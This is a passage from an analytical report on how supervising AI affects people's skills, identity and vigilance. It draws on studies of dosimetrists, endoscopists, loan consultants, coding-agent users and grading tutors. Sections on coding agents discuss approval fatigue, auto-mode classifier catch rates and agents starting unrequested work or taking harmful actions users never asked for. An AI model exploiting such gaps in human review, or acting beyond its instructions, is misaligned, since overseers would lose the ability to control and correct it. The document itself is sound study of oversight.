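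Checking less can also be sensible. If RadPlan's draft is usually as good as the best of four manual plans, most of the extra plans are wasted effort. Staff checked less mainly on routine cases, and a senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. The researchers were more worried about less experienced staff, who sometimes trusted RadPlan too much even on complex cases.

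About six months in, participants began to describe losing skill. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI, and it took them longer than it used to. But the exercise was informal, and the researchers reported no timings from before RadPlan arrived.

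Staff at first called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later, they feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers", and one worried that administrators would see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI". They were less afraid of losing their jobs than of having little chance to use their expertise in them. The administrators did nothing during the study to confirm these fears.

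### Which came first

Ehsan and colleagues report that checking slackened first, skill declined next and occupational identity suffered last. If that order is right, a loss of identity cannot have caused the initial slackening. Automation complacency is a better explanation, since staff saw one good plan after another and gradually checked less carefully. The slackening may even have contributed to the loss of identity, because a person who approves plan after plan without much thought has good reason to feel like a rubber stamp.

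Identity could still affect oversight later. An oncologist who has come to feel like a babysitter may check even less, which would make the job more like babysitting. The study does not show whether this happens, because the researchers did not count missed faults before and after these fears appeared.

The order of events is also uncertain. When the researchers first sought access, many clinicians already thought AI would sideline or replace them, and they saw the researchers as its representatives. So some threat to identity existed before anyone's checking slackened. The sequence also rests partly on workshop drawings, which the researchers and participants combined into a single comic strip, and people who turn a year's experience into a story may make the order of events neater than it was. A dosimetrist may also take months to notice, or admit, that her job means less to her, whereas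 an observer can see immediately that she has made two plans instead of four.

A better test would give the same staff a short identity questionnaire and a few plans with planted faults every month. If they began missing more faults before their questionnaire scores fell, the proposed order of events would be much more convincing.

### Showing colleagues' reasons

When staff raised concerns about relying too much on RadPlan, the researchers added a display next to its predictions. It showed who had made which decisions, when and why, including in similar earlier cases. A note might explain that a foreign patient's visa had limited the choice of treatment, which the AI could not take into account. Only clinicians could see these records, and they could hide their names. The hospital kept the data separate from its performance measures.

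Participants said the display helped them decide when to trust the AI. Seeing colleagues override it reminded them that their own quick approvals might mean they were becoming less vigilant. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues fix the AI's mistakes because it was reassuring that people were still needed. The display may have helped with both oversight and identity, so it is hard to tell whether either improved the other.

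One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. The team used the display's records to resist a staff cut. The count of 23 is the closest the study comes to measuring oversight quality, but it is unclear how many breaches the team missed, or how many it would have caught without the display.

The display may not have protected skill. Staff were reviewing its records by the third workshop, in month six, yet dosimetrists reported a loss of skill in month nine, though they might have lost more without it. Reading about a colleague's decision does not give the same practice as making a plan, and some clinicians found ways to keep practising. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan, much as Bainbridge had recommended for plant operators. A physicist ran a weekly bet, with a coffee for the closest guess, in which colleagues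 predicted RadPlan's output before running it, so that they formed a judgment before the machine could influence it.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The dosimetrists' loss of skill was mostly self-reported. Researchers have better measurements for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

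*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected polyps on the doctor's screen and was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in two periods, the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

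| | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off | After AI arrived, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, the detection rate without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Comparing only the days with and without AI would miss the decline, because the detection rate was about 3 points higher with AI than without it, though no higher than before AI was introduced.

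The most serious objection concerns workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushing. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

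Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that the period was too short for the doctors' skills to have changed much for unrelated reasons. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, and told GI & Hepatology News that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They also cite an experiment in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected support from AI. A doctor who has only stopped looking hard can start again the next day, without the retraining that a lost skill would require.

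Later evidence from Norway makes permanent damage look less likely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

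| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this almost disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase.

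Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. Their results are also compatible with a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from about 28% to 23%, and the study would not have detected a fall limited to smaller polyps.

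Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but it covered only six endoscopists. So AI may help people who are still learning even if it makes experts less attentive.

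None of these studies measured how the doctors felt about their occupation. But a loss of identity seems an unlikely cause of the Polish decline, because the doctors still steered the camera, made the decisions and removed the growths. The AI took over much less of their job than RadPlan took from the dosimetrists.

### Loan consultants who lost the decision

In 2017, an AI system took over every decision on private loans of up to $100,000 from the consultants at one large bank. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 of the bank's loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the German company that supplied the system, which the researchers call CleverLoan.

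Loan consultants used to discuss the request with the customer, check the documents, decide whether to lend and set the terms. Now they enter the customer's details, wait a few minutes and announce the system's decision. They cannot change or overrule it and do not know how the system reached it. They therefore have no causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense and are not really overseers. But their case shows what can happen when an employer keeps a job title and removes the judgment that was central to the job.

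The experienced consultants had had high standing. They described themselves as "creative artists" and "problem solvers", and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. After the bank introduced CleverLoan, one consultant felt more like a "data entry assistant". Another thought the board now valued other kinds of consultants more highly.

The same system raised the standing of people who could not have done the old job. The bank had too many front-desk staff and too few qualified loan consultants, so it gave some of the front-desk staff a short training course and moved them into lending. They had previously greeted customers and filled out transfer forms, and they were pleased to have the same job description as the experts. As with Zuboff's papermakers and Blauner's chemical operators, people's reaction to the job depended on what they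 compared it with.

The newcomers had high morale, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether a decision was wrong and were glad that they did not have to. One liked being able to show a rejected customer the result and avoid a long discussion. Another said that since the system decides, "you can't actually make mistakes". The experienced consultants believed they could explain a rejection better and would cope if the system went offline. An employer using a morale survey to compare the two groups would probably prefer the newcomers, even though the experienced consultants were better equipped to question the system's decisions.

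The experts looked for other ways to be useful. They used CleverLoan's alerts to contact customers who were running into debt, and they spent more time on savings plans and other products. They also stressed how much more they knew than their new colleagues, and some falsified applications.

### Rejecting sound decisions

One consultant explained that CleverLoan would reject a customer who had lived in Germany for less than a year. Changing "one year" to "two years" could turn the rejection into an approval, because the system did not necessarily check this information. Another said people might outsmart the system to help a customer who seemed nice, and perhaps also, subconsciously, to "get back a certain capability".

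This is unusually direct evidence that threatened experts may resist a machine that makes good decisions. The bank had blamed its high default rate on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgments, and defaults fell after CleverLoan took over. The supplier later introduced software to detect manipulation, and it tolerated isolated cases but intervened when it found a cluster at one branch.

However, a system can be better on average and still be wrong about a particular customer. A rule about length of residence will reject some newcomers who would have repaid, and a consultant who has talked to them may be able to identify them. Strich and colleagues do not report how many of the falsified loans defaulted. Another possible explanation for the cheating is that the consultants had no legitimate way to challenge a decision. Even a consultant whose pride was not hurt might have cheated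 to help a deserving customer.

Doctors also report resisting AI when they feel that it threatens their profession. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians. Participants read about Sherlock, a fictional AI system whose treatment recommendations matched those of renowned expert panels 90% of the time. They then rated statements about threats to professional recognition, such as doctors losing their expert status, and to professional capabilities, such as doctors having less control over patients' care. Both kinds of perceived threat predicted resistance, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions."

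Someone can agree with that statement and still accept a good recommendation. The survey measured attitudes to a system nobody had used. A doctor who expects AI to harm patients may reasonably both fear and resist it.

In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the AI helped the less experienced doctors but not the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experts may have disliked the tool too much to use it well. Some found its sound signal disturbing. But the researchers did not record which correct alerts the doctors ignored, and the experts may have had less to gain from the AI.

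Rejecting too many recommendations can do more harm than approving all of them. Suppose an AI system gives good recommendations for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who accepts them all will treat 90 patients well. A suspicious doctor who replaces eight of the ten bad recommendations with good ones, but also replaces 18 of the 90 good recommendations with worse treatments, will treat only 80 patients well.

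Experts whose occupational identity is threatened can also defer too much to AI. One physicist in Ehsan and colleagues' study said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." An employer therefore cannot assume that identity threat shifts everyone's threshold for rejecting the AI's output in the same direction.

### When high-ranking people lose status

None of these workplace studies isolates the effect of losing status. Marr and Thau (2014), in *Falling From Great (And Not So Great) Heights*, came closer by comparing people who had started with high status with those who had started with low status. Fradera (2014) describes their method in *Star performers suffer more than most from a loss in status*.

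Marr and Thau's first study used 186 salary disputes in major league baseball. In each, the player and the club propose a salary, and an arbitrator must choose one. The club often argues its case by criticising the player's health, temperament or team spirit, so a player who loses also loses status. The researchers classed players as high-status if they had won awards or places in All-Star Games. After losing, these players performed significantly worse on the field, while low-status players did not. The analysis controlled for past performance and team results.

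The losing players also got less money than they had asked for, and a club's complaints about a player's health may have accurately predicted a bad season. Laboratory experiments avoided both problems. Participants worked in groups, and rigged feedback convinced some that their teammates ranked them highly. The researchers then told some participants that their teammates now thought less of them, and gave everyone a task to do alone, such as thinking of adjectives for the taste of a chocolate chip cookie. Those who had fallen from a high position did worse than those who had kept it, and worse than people who had lost a similar amount of status from a low position.

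In a further experiment, some participants did a self-affirmation exercise after losing status, which typically involves writing about something they value in themselves or their lives. The exercise restored the performance of those who had ranked high, which suggests that the loss had threatened their sense of who they were and had not just made them doubt the feedback.

Reduced effort may be part of the explanation. In Carson Marr's doctoral thesis, *Slipping down the ladder* (2012), after losing status, high-status people gave up on tasks sooner than low-status people did, and self-affirmation restored their persistence.

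These results may not apply when a whole occupation loses standing. The baseball players and laboratory participants lost standing relative to their peers after being judged personally. When automation lowers the standing of an occupation, as software engineers who feel they are losing their craft may fear, its best member can still rank first among colleagues. Nobody has been singled out, and colleagues can blame the machine together. But the loss may last for years, and a dosimetrist cannot bring back manual planning the way a baseball player can win back respect with a good season. Strich and colleagues' loan consultants resemble the experimental participants more closely because they lost their lead over the front-desk staff as well as their authority to lend.

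Support from colleagues might help less than expected. In *Conflicted About Coworkers*, Marr, Lemay and Park surveyed working adults weekly about their jobs and found that losing status reduced engagement more among people with supportive coworkers. Their experiments suggest that losing status in a friendly group hurts more and gives people mixed feelings about their colleagues. This may not happen when the whole group loses status together. Among content moderators, who share their low standing, support from colleagues was associated with less distress.

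Jussupow and colleagues found that students felt more threatened by AI than experienced physicians did, and resisted it more. Marr and Thau's results, if they applied directly, would imply the opposite, because senior doctors have more status to lose. Perhaps the experienced physicians felt less threatened because they believed they had skills no machine could replace. Students also have most of their careers ahead of them. The survey asked about an imaginary system, so it cannot show whose performance would suffer, but it suggests that rank alone does not predict who feels threatened.

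The baseball and laboratory tasks also required people to do something, such as hit a ball or produce words, whereas an overseer mostly has to notice things, and nobody in these experiments watched for rare faults. A hospital could cheaply try self-affirmation with staff who approve AI plans, but it should count their false alarms as well as the faults they catch. The exercise will not restore lost skill, and a dosimetrist who regains confidence while out of practice may override good plans.

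## Software engineers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and testing the result. A software engineer describes a task, and the agent works until it finishes, gets stuck or needs permission. The engineer usually reviews the code before merging it into the version that the whole team uses. Unlike the dosimetrists, who received an AI draft for one fixed step of their job, engineers can often choose which tasks to delegate and how closely to check the agent's work.

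### From writing code to directing it

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers who used AI assistants. The first, in October 2024, had 158 participants, 95 of whom also completed the second, in April 2025. In the first survey, 80% said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. In the second, 82% said so, and only 2% said they spent more time.

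Engineers did not report a matching increase in time spent reviewing code. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 means much more time, the average rating for reviewing rose from 3.03 in the first survey to 3.15 in the second, a change that could be due to chance. Among engineers who answered both surveys, 40% gave reviewing a higher rating the second time and 23% gave it a lower one. Vella and Blincoe think that much of the saved time goes into "supervisory engineering work", which includes directing the AI as well as evaluating and correcting its output. The questionnaire had no direct question about this, so their idea relies heavily on participants' written comments.

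A small increase in review time may be too little if there is much more code to review. Anthropic (2025) reports that when it adopted its own coding agent, Claude Code, each engineer merged 67% more changes per day. If total review time rose by 10% over the same period, each change would get about a third less review time.

The same study, from August 2025, surveyed 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. One thought that at least 70% of the job was now reviewing and revising code. Over six months, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. But more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The survey was not anonymous and the respondents worked for the company that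 sells Claude, so they may have exaggerated its benefits.

### Four kinds of oversight

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Before an agent started work, the developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. The researchers call this a priori control. The developers then agreed a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces (co-planning). They could follow the agent's log and stop it while it worked (real-time monitoring), and they checked the finished code (post hoc review).

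The developers rarely watched an agent work. Most never chose to read its reasoning during a task, and the others mostly glanced at it. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. This was often sensible, because the tasks were short and a developer can reject bad code before anyone uses it. Later review would not help a safety driver prevent a crash, or help a developer stop an unwatched agent from deleting a database.

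Developers also found the finished code hard to review. Code they had not written took longer to understand, and after each fix they had to check that the agent had not changed anything else. Many took shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who did not care what the agent did in between. But an agent can depart from its plan, and another developer had seen agents start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Others relied on the code passing its tests, which can miss problems the tests don't cover.

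One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a fault. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of epistemic access.

Developers also checked code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious code because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Being answerable to colleagues may therefore encourage careful checking, as it did in some of the experiments on automation bias. However, the interviews relied on developers' own accounts and did not measure how many faults they caught.

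Agents have changed a lot since these interviews. In August 2025, Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A year later, it was promoting Claude Opus 5 as a model that users could leave running for hours. Longer tasks give an agent more time to go wrong before anyone checks, but a better model should make fewer mistakes. The interviews therefore cannot show whether the same shortcuts are now safer or more dangerous.

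In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they worked. Starting from Thomas Sheridan's model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, the researchers developed a seven-stage model that separates monitoring the agent from waiting for it. In Reddit discussions, they found that developers put most of their effort into planning, asked other agents to do some of the checking, and turned corrections they often repeated into standing instructions. The 40-minute sessions were too short to show how developers supervise an agent that runs overnight.

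### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them.

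Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it could also be automation complacency, since those testers had seen at least 50 requests without an obvious problem. Part of it may be a selection effect, if the people who clicked fastest also saw the most requests. Anthropic did not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so the results cannot distinguish difficulty telling unsafe commands from safe ones from a reluctance to object.

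Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a system in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Readers can calculate the overlap between the two from Anthropic's figures.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

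Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review that appears to provide a second safeguard can therefore add almost no protection.

The testers may have been less careful than engineers would be with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it did not say how many safe commands auto mode blocked. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In August 2026, Anthropic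 made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when necessary. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to checking its output himself.

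Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Their occupation and status are the same in both cases. Plans are less frequent and probably give people more to disagree with, which may explain the whole difference. But Anthropic's engineers also said they tended to keep high-level design for themselves, so engineers may look harder at a plan because it concerns the part of the job they still regard as theirs. If so, identity could affect which outputs overseers check carefully as well as how hard they work overall. However, users may also reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they prefer another approach.

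### Craft, authorship and pride

Engineers worried about their occupational identity before agents could do much of their job. *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain* (Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn, 2024) describes a 2023 study that surveyed 35 engineers and interviewed 11 at an American software company where using AI was optional. Junior and senior engineers felt that AI threatened different things, but both groups found ways to protect their occupational identity, which also helped them preserve their skills. This supports the idea that people who still think of a craft as their own have more reason to keep practising it.

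As agents took over more of the coding, engineers expressed their sense of loss more explicitly. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a "craft identity disruption", in which practitioners no longer feel that their work is their own creation or take the same pride in it. An Anthropic employee who had programmed for 25 years called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was central to their job satisfaction.

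Others at Anthropic were pleased. One had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited to get more done, and realised that they enjoyed the results of coding more than coding itself. Some liked working outside their speciality, including a backend engineer who built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the designers. Anthropic concluded that people's reactions seemed to depend on which parts of engineering they found most meaningful. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) argues that a person's role in software development may matter as well as their seniority.

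*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that when engineers program with AI, they talk to colleagues less, concentrate deeply less often and feel less in control of the code. These differences were greater for more experienced engineers. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an engineering leader who said that some Anthropic employees found working with Claude Code lonely.

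Some of what engineers miss is also useful for oversight. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) reports that Kent Beck, a well-known programmer, used to love knowing his code well enough to tell what a change in one place would do elsewhere. A reviewer needs the same knowledge to see that a harmless-looking change will break something. An engineer who has lost it may become a worse reviewer, even if they don't mind the loss. The paper itself is optimistic and concludes that the craft "has changed shape".

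Reviewing can also become less rewarding. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes a developer who says that even a colleague's bad code can contain "pieces of brilliance" that reveal deep understanding, whereas in AI slop "there is nothing". Reviewers who expect to find nothing interesting may read less carefully. But the paper studied how developers discuss the burden of AI-assisted work, so it probably underrepresents contented reviewers.

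Using AI can also lower an engineer's standing with colleagues. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants trusted developers who used AI heavily "much less" to know what their own code was doing. Such distrust may lead reviewers, including this participant, to check those developers' code more carefully.

In the same surveys, 84% of engineers said both times that AI had made them more productive. The share who said it had worsened at least one of three aspects of their experience (mental effort, speed of feedback and ability to stay absorbed in the work) rose from 14% to 27%. The most common complaint was difficulty staying absorbed. Average ratings for all three were still better than neutral, and changes in experience were not significantly related to changes in reported productivity, so engineers can apparently enjoy the work less without feeling less productive. However, nobody in these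 studies counted the bugs that engineers missed, so a decline in the quality of their reviews could have gone unnoticed.

### Motivation and mental fatigue

Experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 suggest that using AI can reduce people's motivation even when the task is not their craft. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments in which 3,500 participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Those who used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second without it reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, an article by the same researchers, says that AI improved both the quality and the efficiency of the work.

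These results are only indirectly relevant to reviewing. Participants' motivation fell when they returned to working alone, not while they were checking the AI's output. Their tasks were also short and unlikely to be central to their identity, and motivation and boredom were self-reported. The findings may be more relevant to deskilling. Some Anthropic engineers solve problems without Claude to maintain their skills, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. If working by hand feels duller after using an agent, fewer engineers will keep practising this way.

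Supervising agents can also be tiring. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity, and linked it to intensive oversight and the extra workload AI creates. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

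ITPro reports that "brain fry" affected 18% of people in software engineering, compared with 26% in marketing and about 9% of managers and leaders. Managers also supervise work they did not do, so their lower rate suggests that oversight may not be exhausting in general. But managers may use AI less, and the people who report to them can usually explain themselves and remember last week's conversation.

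Bedard and colleagues associate brain fry with more errors, decision fatigue and a stronger intention to quit. A survey is a poor way to count missed faults, because people cannot report a fault they never noticed. Still, fatigue is a serious alternative to identity as an explanation for bad reviews. An engineer who has spent the day switching between four agents may approve code without reading it and complain that the job has lost its meaning, and the workload could cause both.

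### The case for ending mandatory human review

If people check agents' work badly and dislike doing it, teams could stop asking them to. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should no longer require a person to review every change. Reviews are meant to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and Monperrus thinks agents can now do all of this more cheaply. He cites research at Microsoft in which human reviewers rarely caught deep logic errors and commented mostly on style, small improvements and the code's purpose.

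Monperrus is especially critical of having agents write code and people review it. Agents can produce hundreds of lines with a subtle error that nobody will see by reading them. The code looks right, passes its tests and takes too much effort to scrutinize properly, so the reviewer gives it what he calls a rubber stamp.

Engineers also have limited time for review. Suppose each engineer on a team produces two changes a day, and each change takes half an hour to review. Each engineer then spends an average of an hour a day reviewing, or 12.5% of an eight-hour day, which is within the 10–15% that Monperrus cites for large organisations. If agents triple the number of changes, reviewing will take three hours a day. If the engineers still have only one hour, they can spend ten minutes on each change, and their reviews would probably get worse even if they enjoyed the work.

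Monperrus proposes that an independent agent should review each routine change. People would decide only when an agent is uncertain or when a change is high-risk, introduces a new architecture, or affects regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

Anthropic's experiment supports Monperrus on routine permission requests, where people added almost nothing to the automatic check. But approving a command in a few seconds is very different from reading a colleague's code for half an hour, so the 13.6% catch rate is not a reliable estimate for code review. Monperrus also relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software problems. The best agents now solve more than 80% of its tasks, up from about 1.7% for early systems. However, the test measures how well agents repair code, not how well they find faults in code that looks finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues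 cite studies in which agents' repairs passed the tests but did not work properly.

Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent could miss the kind of weakness that a similar agent tends to introduce, and suggests requiring several agents, potentially based on different models, to agree. This would help if their mistakes are independent, but otherwise their agreement will be as misleading as that of the raters who all copied one model. A human reviewer who is worse than an agent overall can still be useful if they notice problems the agent misses. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, and it took experience to see the problem.

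### The reviewers who remain

Under Monperrus's proposal, engineers would make few decisions, and those would be difficult. If a team merged 1,000 changes a month and agents referred 2% of them to ten engineers, each engineer would review two a month. They would have less practice than today's reviewers and would know less about the surrounding code, because they would not have seen the other 980 changes. Because their cases would be harder, they would also make more mistakes per case without being any less careful, as content moderators do when AI takes the easy cases.

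Supervising Claude requires coding skills that may fade through relying on Claude, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried about this much more than about losing the ability to code independently. Another admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. They may be right if they have weeks to practise, but a reviewer deciding today whether to block a release needs the skills already. The fall in Polish endoscopists' detection rate when they worked without AI is a reason for caution, even though its cause is uncertain.

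Training new reviewers could be harder still. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's work because they had learned to program "the hard way". Junior colleagues were asking senior engineers fewer questions, although one senior engineer conceded that Claude gave juniors better answers and helped them learn faster. Without routine reviews, juniors would also have fewer chances to see what experienced engineers object to. Monperrus recognises this risk and recommends pair programming and structured mentoring, which would take up some of the time his proposal saves.

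This shift could raise or lower reviewers' standing. A small group of experts with the power to stop a dangerous release might have more prestige than the colleagues who now take turns reading routine changes. Monperrus expects many developers to welcome the shift, since surveys consistently find reviewing to be among the least enjoyable parts of their job. But if the agents make the real judgment and the company needs a person mainly to sign for it, the reviewer will resemble the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

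Which of these happens would depend on whether reviewers have time to investigate, can refuse a change without harming their careers, and are skilled enough to know when to, rather than on their title alone. A company could help by also sending them a random sample of routine changes, some with planted faults, and telling them afterwards what they missed. If the ten engineers shared forty such changes a month, at half an hour each, each engineer would spend two hours a month on them. The engineers would get regular practice and feedback, and the company would learn how often its agents approve something that a person would have stopped.

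## University tutors who reviewed an AI assistant for a semester

Uber, the US Air Force and the airlines changed overseers' jobs to reduce risk, keep staff or put more cars on the road, and researchers studied what followed. In their study of eight statistics tutors, Faas and colleagues redesigned the job themselves. They think badly designed work can make oversight fail as well as burden the people who do it, and they wanted to see how much a better screen could help.

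### Five characteristics of good work

Faas and colleagues take their idea of good work from *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024), which merges two older theories. In 1976, Greg Oldham and Richard Hackman identified five job characteristics that matter for motivation, but they left out demands such as workload. The job demands-resources model of 2001 included demands, but its list of helpful job features has grown to more than 30, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*. Parker and Knight sorted the most important features into five groups, which Faas and colleagues applied to oversight.

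| Characteristic | In any job | For an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, problems to solve | Varied cases and a contribution that matters |
| Mastery | Feedback and a clear role | Understanding the AI and one's own role, and seeing what interventions achieve |
| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | Choosing when and how to monitor and intervene |
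| Relational | Social support, work that matters to others, contact with those who benefit | Connection with other overseers and with the people affected |
| Tolerable | Little overload, and few conflicts within the job or with home life | A manageable load and a clear division of work between person and AI |

"Mastery" here means having the information needed to do a job well, not being good at it. Esteem is not one of the five characteristics, so a job could have all of them and still have low status. An experiment based on this model tests the effects of making the work better, which may or may not raise its status.

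Parker and Knight checked the grouping with questionnaires from 1,107 workers. They also surveyed another sample of 573 people three times and found that each characteristic predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or indirectly, through factors such as finding the work meaningful. Among 108 employees, some characteristics also correlated with how managers rated their performance. But managers may give their best people the best work, which would produce the same correlation.

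Studies of deliberate redesigns provide stronger evidence. *How work redesign interventions affect performance* (2019) reviewed 55 of them and found that 39 improved performance, two harmed it and 14 had mixed results. The review attributes the gains to motivation, learning and quicker responses to problems, which could also explain the gain when factory operators received authority to fix faults. The true success rate is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to publish studies of redesigns that worked.

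### From grading tests to checking an AI's grades

To adapt the model to oversight, Faas and colleagues held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. In groups of three, the participants checked an AI's grades for student tests, discussed what it was like, and returned for a second session to design a better interface on paper.

One participant blamed the layout for the urge to regrade every test. Others felt useless, bored or lazy. Some groups therefore left out a button for accepting individual grades, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to judge every test. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other tutors, and another wanted an animated penguin that danced when a student answered well.

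The researchers turned these ideas and the SMART model into 12 design considerations. They avoided the word "rules" because improving one characteristic can damage another. For example, a friendly, human-like AI might make a reviewer less lonely but also less critical.

The workshops also suggest that making oversight more meaningful can bias it. One participant looked for tests that had received too many points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about lowering grades. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more. Fair grading requires both checks. If reviewers mainly do the one that feels kind, they will correct harsh mistakes and leave generous ones, and average grades will rise.

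### What the tutors disliked

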